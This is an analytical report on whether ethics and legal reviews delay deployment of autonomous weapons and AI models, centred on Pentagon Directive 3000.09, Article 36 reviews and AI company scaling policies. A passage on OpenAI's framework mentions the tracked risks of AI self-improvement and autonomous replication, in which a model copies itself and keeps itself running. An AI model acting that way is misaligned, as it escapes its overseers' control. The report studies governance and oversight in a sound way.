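# Do ethics and legal reviews delay the deployment of autonomous capabilities?

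## What are these reviews, and how could we tell whether they delay anything?

Armed forces and AI companies both formally review autonomous systems before putting them into use. An autonomous system, loosely defined, can act for some time without a person directing each step. Armed forces review weapons that can find and attack targets on their own, checking whether each weapon is lawful, reliable and under enough human control. AI companies review general-purpose AI models, checking whether a model has become capable of serious harm and whether its safeguards are good enough.

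Ethics and legal reviews could slow deployment because somebody has to wait for an approval, or they could change very little because the reviewers usually work for the organisation that wants the system. Evidence about which of these happens is unusually hard to get.

### Three kinds of review

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a senior review of some autonomous weapons on top of the usual testing and acquisition checks. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the research chief must approve the weapon before formal development. The first two must approve it again, along with the acquisition chief, before fielding, the point at which it goes to the forces that will use it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense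 can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, though the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver. The directive may change soon, because the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days in mid-2026 to review and update it, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

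Legal reviews of new weapons are older and, at least formally, far more widespread. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies from the first study of a weapon to its adoption, so one weapon may be reviewed several times. Each state picks its own reviewers. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) compares the six states that had shared their procedures with the Red Cross. Four used a committee and two relied on a single official. According to the guide, a state must halt a weapon that its reviewers find unlawful. Two of the six states allowed a higher authority to revisit the finding: the government in Sweden and the Defense Department's general counsel in the United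 States. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but observers know of fewer than 20 countries that conduct such reviews (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Article 36 covers only law, but at the Pentagon the senior officials must check AI-enabled weapons against the department's own ethical principles.

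AI companies write their own rules in scaling policies, which are published statements of what a company must assess and safeguard before it trains or releases a more capable model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach, gives the assessment to an internal Safety Advisory Group. That group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The timing depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two: a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies on risk reports and some external review.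 According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier version, special cases require approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say over who sits on that board. Companies can also change these policies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research.

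### What autonomy means in a weapon and in a model

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, so a missile that steers itself to a target the operator chose is still semi-autonomous. Under the Pentagon's directive, a "specific group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank.

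These definitions depend on intended use as well as engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US defence company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. By his account, a weapon technically capable of autonomy was being used as a semi-autonomous one. This matters for measuring the effect of reviews, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. An armed service can therefore avoid submitting a weapon for that review by keeping an operator's decision in the design.

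General AI models don't select targets, so autonomy in them means the ability to plan and carry out a long series of actions, such as writing software, running it and fixing what went wrong, with little or no supervision. This ability comes in degrees, and companies worry about particular uses of it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework has the company track AI self-improvement as an established risk but treat autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running, as a research category for which it is still developing tests. The military and commercial definitions don't match exactly. Just Security observes that a model that plans an attack but leaves the firing to something else has no clear place in the Pentagon's categories.

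### Five things a review can do

A review can stop a system, delay it, change it, or deter people from proposing it. It can also ratify a decision that others have already made, approving it without change or delay.

A refusal should be the easiest effect to recognise. The Pentagon's flow chart for the senior review includes the outcome "Do not develop or field the system". That outcome would produce a signed decision, probably followed by a cancelled contract or a deleted budget line. A delay leaves a record of when the system was otherwise ready, when it was approved, and what happened in between.

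Legal reviewers can also reshape a capability, by demanding changes to a weapon or approving it on conditions, and this is easier to overlook than a refusal or a delay. Lawand and colleagues want those conditions written into the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how forces may use their weapons. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes civilians from combatants accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and advise commanders on the conditions in which to use it. It would then arrive on schedule with its hardware unchanged, but its users could do less with it, and a count of only refusals and missed deadlines would not include that effect.

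Reviews that only ratify earlier decisions produce a record of approvals, typically quick and without conditions, for systems that already had funding and a launch date. There is almost no record of deterrence, because engineers don't file reports about ideas they drop informally.

A review that prevents weapons and one that approves everything can look identical from outside. Suppose two agencies each submitted eight weapons for review last year and received eight approvals. At the first, engineers had twenty designs and abandoned twelve because they expected the reviewers to refuse them. At the second, there were only eight designs, and the reviewers would have approved anything. The public record would show eight approvals out of eight at both agencies and omit the twelve weapons that the first agency's review prevented.

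This problem is harder in the Pentagon's case, because for years there were no known cases to count. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had the mix of autonomy and lethality that triggers the review, or officials had waived it for any that did. A third possibility is that the directive deterred the Pentagon from pursuing such weapons. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, reports that some Pentagon leaders read the 2012 directive as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems, although it prohibited none. If those leaders rejected ideas for that reason, the directive held weapons back without a review. Kahn does not name a weapon that this happened to, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

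### Delayed compared with what?

A review delays a deployment if the deployment would have happened earlier without it. Nobody can observe when that would have been, which is known as the counterfactual problem. The usual approach is to compare the deployment with that of a similar weapon that was exempt, a weapon with a waiver, or another country's programme, or to compare the same organisation before and after it changed its rules. None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of the review. For instance, officials grant waivers to weapons they want urgently, and those weapons probably also get money and testing time sooner, so skipping the review may have had little to do with how quickly they arrive.

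The length of a review is also a poor guide to the delay it causes, because a review delays deployment only if other work waits for it. Take an invented weapon that needs eighteen months of testing and a six-month review. If the reviewers start in month six, they finish in month twelve, and the weapon is ready in month eighteen, just as it would have been without them. The review has added nothing. If they start only when the testing ends, the weapon is ready in month twenty-four and the review has added six months. A start in month fifteen would add three. In general,

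added delay = max(0, *s* + *r* − *w*)

where *s* is the month in which the review starts, *r* is its length in months, and *w* is the month in which everything else is ready. "Everything else" includes the factory. If production cannot begin until month thirty, then even the review that starts after testing adds nothing.

The formula leaves out rework, which may matter more than the review itself. Suppose the reviewers finish in month twelve and demand a change, and the redesign and retesting take ten months. The weapon is then ready in month twenty-two, four months late, although the review ran entirely alongside the tests. Early objections can also save time. Lawand and colleagues recommend review at the earliest possible stage partly so that a state does not spend years on a weapon it cannot lawfully use.

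The real rules allow both patterns. Before fielding, the Pentagon's senior officials must verify how the weapon was tested under realistic conditions, so at least the last part of their review has to follow the testing. Much of the rest, such as the checks on training and the legal review, could start sooner. Article 36 reviews are spread over the life of a project, and Buchan suggests that the final round can be lighter where an earlier one has cleared the weapon. Similarly, under OpenAI's rule for "High" models, building the safeguards causes no delay if the company sees the capability coming, but could cause a substantial one if it discovers the capability just before launch.

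### Who supplies the evidence

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. States tend to conduct Article 36 reviews in secret and often classify the results, as Buchan notes, and the campaign group Article 36 (2016) points out that no international body checks whether states comply. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that a Pentagon official, asked at a January 2023 briefing whether any weapons had gone through the senior review, would not comment on individual weapons. Some information is available, however. Lawand and colleagues recorded in 2006 that most American legal reviews were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests, and Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, though it goes to the defence committees rather than the public. The public record probably understates refusals, because a weapon that reaches the troops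 tends to become visible eventually, while one rejected while it was still on paper may never do so.

The people who do talk often have a stake in the answer. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an interview in which Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the directive, praised its approach as "very responsible". He may well have been right, but he was unlikely to call his own policy useless or obstructive. A programme manager who has missed a deadline has the opposite incentive, because it is more comfortable to blame a slow approval than a weapon that does not work. People who complain about approvals also tend to be vague about which one they mean. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth aimed at lengthy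 approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Those processes cover a lot besides ethics and law, so it would be a mistake to count the guidance as evidence against ethics or legal reviews.

Company announcements need similar care, because a company that says it has held back a model is also advertising its caution and the model's power. Sworn testimony is better evidence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had used its authority to delay model releases. Kolter had an interest in describing his own committee as useful, but he also risked a penalty if he testified falsely.

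There are no records of proposals that people never made, so the best indirect evidence is interviews with engineers, internal messages disclosed in litigation, and changes in what people propose after a rule ends.

Knowing that a system was reviewed and whether it was later deployed is therefore not enough to tell whether the review delayed it.

| Claim | What would support it | What falls short |
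|---|---|---|
| The review stopped the system | A dated refusal of a system that had funding and a customer, with no later approval under a waiver or a new name | A programme that ended after a review, where failed tests or a budget cut would explain it equally well |
| The review delayed it | Dates showing that everything else was ready and people were waiting for the approval, or for changes the reviewers demanded | The length of the review, or a complaint about "approvals" in general |
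| The review reshaped it | A difference between the proposed and the final design or permitted use, and a document or witness linking it to the reviewers | A restriction that the developers would have wanted anyway because the technology was unreliable |
| The review deterred people | Testimony or internal papers from people who dropped or altered an idea because of the review, or a rise in proposals after the rule loosened and little else changed | An absence of proposals |
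| The review ratified a decision | Unconditional approvals of systems whose funding and launch date came first, especially where the reviewers knew of serious faults | A high approval rate |

More than one of these can be true of the same system. For example, reviewers may delay a weapon for three months and also narrow its use. A case that meets none of the tests stays open rather than counting as ratification, even when the only visible fact is that the system went ahead.

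## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require?

Directive 3000.09 sets standards for all weapons with autonomous functions and requires some of them to go to senior officials, who are free to approve them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a number of news reports wrongly describe a ban.

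The confusion is understandable, because a weapon that selects its own targets is not allowed until those officials approve it. According to Just Security, the directive means that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That goes further than the text, which describes how a service could get such a weapon approved but not whether any service has done so.

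### Which weapons it covers

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive applies to the whole department and covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (for example, by laser or wire), mines, unexploded ordnance, or anything that isn't a weapon system.

Some of these gaps are large. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, which Horowitz, then the official in charge of it, said other policies already governed, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It also does not cover software that recommends targets to commanders, because such software is not a weapon system, as Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still)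 Has a Definition Problem*. This software could propose hundreds of targets a day without a senior review, provided that people decided which ones to pass to the weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that modern warfare has moved past the directive's focus on the drone or munition. The directive also binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

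Early research does not need the senior review either. The first approval comes before "formal development", which for most weapons starts only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design. The second comes before fielding, which the directive defines as operational use, excluding tests, exercises and experiments. A service can therefore build a prototype and fire it on a range before any senior official has approved it. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experimental at that time. The review therefore could not yet have delayed them.

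The directive classifies the weapons it covers by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator must choose what to attack, but the weapon can find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the impact. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, as long as the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile's seeker will detect only the targets they chose. A weapon that selects its own targets is an autonomous weapon system even if an operator watches and can stop it, an arrangement often called "human on the loop".

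### What every covered weapon must meet

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. It also explains that judgement means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. So a commander who sends a weapon into a particular valley for half an hour, understanding what it will attack there and how it might fail, could meet the standard without anyone approving each strike.

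Human Rights Watch objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The text is indeed unclear on both points, which makes the standard's effect on deployment hard to predict. A sceptical official could use it to demand a redesign, while a willing one could accept almost any weapon that came with good training and clear instructions.

The directive requires engineers to check a weapon's hardware and software, and the weapon must go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. If the developers change the weapon after its initial operational testing, they must test it again to make sure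 its safety features still work. For weapons that use AI, developers must also show that engineers can reprogram them quickly with new data.

The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so the directive does not demand perfection. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

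These duties apply whichever purchasing route a service uses, and each weapon also needs a legal review. All of these requirements still apply to a weapon that avoids the senior review, so the time spent on required testing is not delay caused by that review.

### How the senior review works

A service that wants to develop an autonomous weapon sends its request to the under secretary for policy. Before doing so, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group whether the weapon needs a senior review and what problems the reviewers are likely to raise. The group includes staff from the policy, acquisition and research offices, the general counsel's office, the joint staff, the chief AI officer and the director of operational testing. It advises the senior officials during the review but makes no decisions.

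Three senior officials must approve a weapon at each stage, and any one of them can block it. The acquisition chief replaces the research chief for the approval before fielding. The officials must verify the following points.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The weapon, training and tactics have demonstrated that they can |
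| Limits on attacks | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Test plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
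| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles and strategy | Its use will be consistent with both |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first round deals mostly with designs and plans, so a service can prepare for it while engineers are still maturing the technology. The second deals mostly with results. By then the service has spent most of its development money, which probably makes it harder for officials to refuse. The directive sets no deadline for either decision, so its text allows both quick approval and long delay.

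The AI principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable", for example, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. It's unclear how strictly the principles are enforced. A congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

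### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if the service does not intend to use them autonomously in any mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle one by one. These weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people.
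- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

The exemption for occupied bases and crewed ships suits older air defences such as the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which have automatic modes for mass missile attacks. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser because, as Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, notes, it omits the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks (Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*). Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. The outlet's reporter adds that enemy tanks count as equipment but usually have people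 inside. The wording does allow that reading, although an operator would still have to be able to stop the attack.

Exempt weapons go through the ordinary approval process. The directive calls for the Pentagon's acquisition rules to make programmes record why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box for programmes to tick, which the 2012 version of the directive lacked. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

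A weapon needs three approvals at each stage of the review. Any one of the four reviewing officials (the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review for "urgent military need." The directive does not define that phrase or say when a waiver expires.

A waiver probably does not remove the legal review. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive explicitly excluded that review from what could be waived, and the 2023 version dropped the exclusion. But a separate paragraph of the 2023 version still requires the services to have their weapons legally reviewed, and the waiver clause does not mention that paragraph. Under a waiver, lawyers would probably still have to review the weapon, but the senior officials would no longer have to verify that they had.

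### One munition in three versions

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose the Army wants to buy one and is considering three versions with the same airframe, camera and warhead. The directive's flowchart is a series of yes-or-no questions about a proposed weapon. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon goes through ordinary acquisition; otherwise, it goes to the senior review.

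**The operator picks the target.** The munition sends back video, and a soldier marks one truck. The munition then follows the truck and hits it, even if the enemy jams the radio link. Under the flowchart, a weapon goes to ordinary acquisition if an earlier senior review already covers it or if the service intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. This munition is semi-autonomous because the soldier chose the truck. If the Army added a setting that let the munition choose trucks itself, and intended to use that setting, the whole weapon would lose the semi-autonomous exemption.

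**It defends a base under supervision.** An operator at an occupied base switches the system on in the evening. Forty enemy drones arrive during the night, and the munitions select which ones to ram while the operator watches and can call them off. This version is an autonomous weapon system because no person selects the individual drones. It fits the next exemption because it is operator-supervised, attacks only equipment and protects an occupied base from a saturation attack, so it also goes through ordinary acquisition. It would lose the exemption if it also attacked the people launching the drones, or if the operator had no realistic chance to stop it before it did unacceptable damage.

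An Army commander might order a munition to search a ten-kilometre square on its own for forty minutes and attack any tank of a certain model. A model of tank is too broad to count as a specific target group, so the munition is selecting its own targets. It also isn't defending anything, and its warhead is lethal, so none of the directive's exemptions applies and the Army must request a senior review.

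The Army would then have to show, among other things, that the munition stays inside its square, stops after forty minutes and can distinguish the tank from a tractor. If the officials are not convinced, they refuse approval. The flowchart has no option for conditional approval, but the directive does not prohibit the Army from narrowing the design and asking again. If the officials approve, the Army can start formal development and must come back before fielding. If they approve the munition for open desert and the Army later wants to use it in towns, the new version would need its own approvals before formal development and again before fielding, because towns are a substantially different environment.

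The Army could avoid all of this by buying the version with an operator, but that version needs a working radio link until the soldier has marked the target. An enemy who jams the link before then can defeat the weapon.

Real cases can be harder to classify. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for the individual tanks, or whether doing so would break the link to the original human decision. If they may search, the swarm looks much more like the munition that finds its own targets. The working group can advise on such a question only when a service asks it to, which means much depends on how the service describes its weapon.

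### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. The basic structure of two approvals stayed the same. These are the main differences.

| Point | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | None | One page, showing which weapons need the senior review |
| Working group | None | A permanent group that advises the services and the reviewers |
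| AI principles | None, since the Pentagon adopted them only in 2020 | Weapons that use AI must follow them |
| Modified weapons | Changes require more testing, with no explicit rule on repeating the senior review | A new review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved |
| Specific target group | No definition | A particular group, not a general class or model |
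| Supervised defence | Exempt for occupied bases and crewed platforms | Also exempt for defence over a network from another location, and for uncrewed vehicles |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
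| Waiver | The reviewing officials request it together, and it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of them can request it, with no stated exception for the legal review |

The missing rule on lost radio links probably matters less than it seems. A drone designed to pick new targets when it loses contact would have an autonomous mode, so it would not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption anyway.

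*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", and Horowitz told reporters that its timing came from a rule requiring the Pentagon to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also mentions changes in the department and the world.

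Human Rights Watch agrees that the revision changed little, but objects that it left the main loopholes in place, especially the waiver and the undefined standard of human judgement. It also criticises the softer wording on testing and the removal of several references to "control". A Pentagon official replied that the department had removed "control" for technical accuracy, because the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

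The 2023 definition of "unintended engagement" still includes unacceptable collateral damage as well as attacks on the wrong target. The group's worry that it leaves out harm to civilians from damage to infrastructure therefore seems overstated. But the group could have criticized the waivers more strongly, because the revision made them easier to request.

Some of these changes go beyond clarification, and they could mean more senior reviews for some weapons and fewer for others. Scharre calls the rule on modified weapons particularly consequential. A weapon could have to go back to the senior officials several times as its software develops, if the changes are large enough. However, a supervised defensive weapon on an uncrewed ship no longer needs the senior approval that the old rules required.

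The procedural changes may have mattered as much as the new exemptions. Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 version, it wasn't clear whom a programme should talk to or how to start a review. That confusion could delay a service by months or lead it to drop an idea, even if no official objected to the weapon. The revised directive provides an address for requests, a flowchart and a group to consult. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association expected this to give commanders and project managers the go-ahead, since they would now know which criteria they had to satisfy. Their obligations may soon change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders another update of the directive and annual reviews of it.

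## Has the Pentagon's senior review ever held up a weapon?

There is no public evidence that the senior review has ever stopped, delayed or approved a weapon. Officials acknowledged that nobody had used it by 2022, ten years after the directive created it. Since early 2023 they have refused to discuss its use, apart from one remark suggesting that the review had come into use.

Most of the dispute is about why nobody used it for so long, and in particular whether it deterred people from proposing weapons.

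### What officials have disclosed

Pentagon officials used to answer questions about the review fairly plainly. A spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, and that year the Congressional Research Service knew of none that had, as Kahn notes. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, who had recently taken charge of the directive, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had triggered the complete review. His answer also makes it less likely that officials had been quietly waiving it. Someone must recognise that a weapon needs the review before anyone can ask for a waiver, and he would probably have counted that recognition as triggering the review.

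Officials' answers changed in January 2023, when they would not comment on specific weapons at a briefing. Breaking Defense dates the briefing to 30 January, five days after the revised directive took effect. The refusal looks more like a new decision about what to disclose than a sign that a weapon had entered the review. The question was about the previous decade, which Horowitz had discussed openly the year before, and five days is very little time for a service to have submitted anything under the new rules.

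Better evidence comes from August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI said at a conference, "We have started that process," and added that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The most natural reading is that at least one weapon had entered the senior review, but the expert may have meant only that the new working group had begun advising the services. Horowitz had said earlier that summer that there were always "lots of conversations" going on about different systems, but neither he nor the expert named a weapon.

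Spokespeople have also disclosed little. In September 2023, one told DefenseScoop that the department was always evaluating which reviews its potential systems needed, but could not comment on any particular weapon. DefenseScoop then asked whether declining to comment was official policy and got no explanation. That November, a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). She could have answered yes or no without identifying a weapon, as the department had done in 2019.

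Bajak also found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have such weapons within a few years. If they were right, some weapons should have reached the review by now, unless officials waived it. Nothing public shows that a weapon has reached the review or that officials have waived it. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. In July, Just Security wrote that it knew of no reports that the military had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no official statement denying that it was deploying any. It said Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, might eventually produce such a weapon.

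The Pentagon also has not published how long a review takes. While still in office, Horowitz called getting the approvals "a huge bureaucratic lift" in a conversation published in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). But in 2025, after leaving the Pentagon, he wrote that the reviews use "a simple checklist" based on existing rules and place no undue burden on a service.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Once a weapon has passed its tests and its legal review, its sponsors may have little left to prove, but they must still get signatures from several of the Pentagon's most senior officials twice. The difference matters for delay because a service can prepare its evidence in advance but has much less control over how quickly an under secretary decides.

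### Why nobody used it for ten years

In a 2022 piece for CSIS, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, suggested that perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigour was that no organisation in the department "has even tried" to pass it. By his count, a service had to meet eleven requirements beyond the usual ones, with considerable evidence for each.

This is weak evidence. If nobody applies, that shows at most that people expected the review to be hard or didn't think a weapon was worth the trouble, not how strictly senior officials would have treated a request. Another possible reason for not applying is that people misunderstood the policy, as two officers did in the opening of Allen's article.

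Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said in February 2021 that existing policy gave his office no authority to take the human out of the loop. Allen replies that the directive allowed the kind of autonomy Pelini needed and expressly exempted it from the senior review. Two months later, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a person had to be involved in any decision to use lethal force against another human, which he believed was well within Pentagon policy. The directive contained no such requirement. Officers who think a weapon is forbidden have no reason to seek approval for it, regardless of how many requirements the review has.

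Kahn's report that some leaders saw the directive as a barrier fits this explanation better than Allen's. So does Horowitz's account of the years before the revision, when many people inside the Pentagon believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited. He argues that such myths create "imaginary — and then real" barriers, because fear of bureaucratic constraints, rather than the state of the technology, holds people back.

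The three accounts agree that the confusion existed, and the officers' statements were on the record. It is less certain that the confusion held back any weapons. None of the three accounts includes an example of a weapon that a service abandoned. Kahn and Horowitz have written together, so their accounts are not fully independent. Allen and Horowitz both think the policy is basically sound, which gives them a reason to blame misreadings of it rather than the policy.

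Pelini comes closest to providing a case. His job was to decide what counter-drone weapons should be able to do, so a mistaken belief about the rules could have affected what the military asked companies to build. But it isn't known what he would have requested if he had read the directive correctly. Murray's case is harder to interpret, because he described the limit as "where I draw the line". A general who personally wants a human to make lethal decisions would probably insist on one even without the directive.

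If Pelini's misunderstanding delayed a weapon, the senior review did not directly cause the delay, because the weapon would have been exempt. A clear explanation of the existing rule might have helped him, but requiring fewer signatures or setting a deadline for the reviewers would not have.

Another possibility is that hardly anything qualified for review. The most advanced programmes were still experimental in early 2023, so the review didn't cover them. Horowitz writes that some weapons that were science fiction in 2012 had become technically possible only by the time of the revision. Older defensive weapons, such as the Navy's Phalanx gun, were exempt. This would explain the empty record even if the review deterred no one.

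Immature technology can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Israeli Harpy drone, an offensive autonomous weapon, dates from the early 1990s. According to CSIS, it can circle over an area for up to nine hours, wait for signals that match a library of enemy radars, and attack the source with no human in the loop. Because it searches for targets rather than defending a base or a ship, an American service that wanted to field something similar would probably have needed the senior review, but none applied. Perhaps the services had other ways to destroy radars and didn't want such a weapon, or perhaps the directive deterred them; the lack of applications fits either explanation.

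Services may also have avoided the review by leaving the final decision to an operator, as Anduril's chief executive described for the Altius. But they have other reasons to want an operator. Just Security points out that the military's restraint often stems from technical weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking and unexpected interactions with the surroundings.

The Replicator initiative shows how hard these motives are to separate. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within two years. DefenseScoop reported that she said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapon systems. That may have been correct, because a drone can fly itself without choosing what to attack. But an organisation that wanted to keep a rushed programme away from two senior reviews would probably say the same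 thing. Hicks had signed the revised directive and, as Deputy Secretary, could also have waived the review for any Replicator weapon that needed it. It is not publicly known which of these routes, if any, the Pentagon used.

Finally, a weapon might have needed the review without anyone noticing, because the 2012 version had no box for programmes to tick. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, presents the new box as a way to keep weapons from being missed, but does not claim that any were. If one was, the spokesperson's 2019 statement could have been an honest mistake.

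The most likely explanation is that few weapons were far enough along to need the review, and that some people who might have proposed more weapons thought they weren't allowed to. Direct evidence supports both parts. Allen's explanation works only if people understood the review well enough to be put off by its requirements, but his own examples suggest that several did not.

### What would tell the explanations apart

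The most useful evidence is probably in the files of the working group that advises the services. Suppose the services asked the group about fifteen weapons and later submitted three for review. Some of the other twelve might have been exempt or might have failed their tests, but correspondence could show whether a service had dropped or redesigned any of them to avoid the review.

The exemption records that the 2023 directive calls for could help in a similar way. If a programme's early designs let the weapon choose its own targets, and designers added an operator soon after lawyers pointed out that the weapon would need senior approval, that would be good evidence that the review had changed the weapon. The exemption would be much weaker evidence of this if the design had included an operator from the beginning.

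A change in the number of requests after 2023 would also give some evidence of what had held requests back. If the main obstacle was confusion, requests should have risen soon after the Pentagon clarified the rules, including requests for weapons that had long been feasible, such as radar-hunting drones. If it was immature technology, requests should have risen more gradually, as particular programmes left the experimental stage. If the review was too demanding, clearer instructions should have made little difference.

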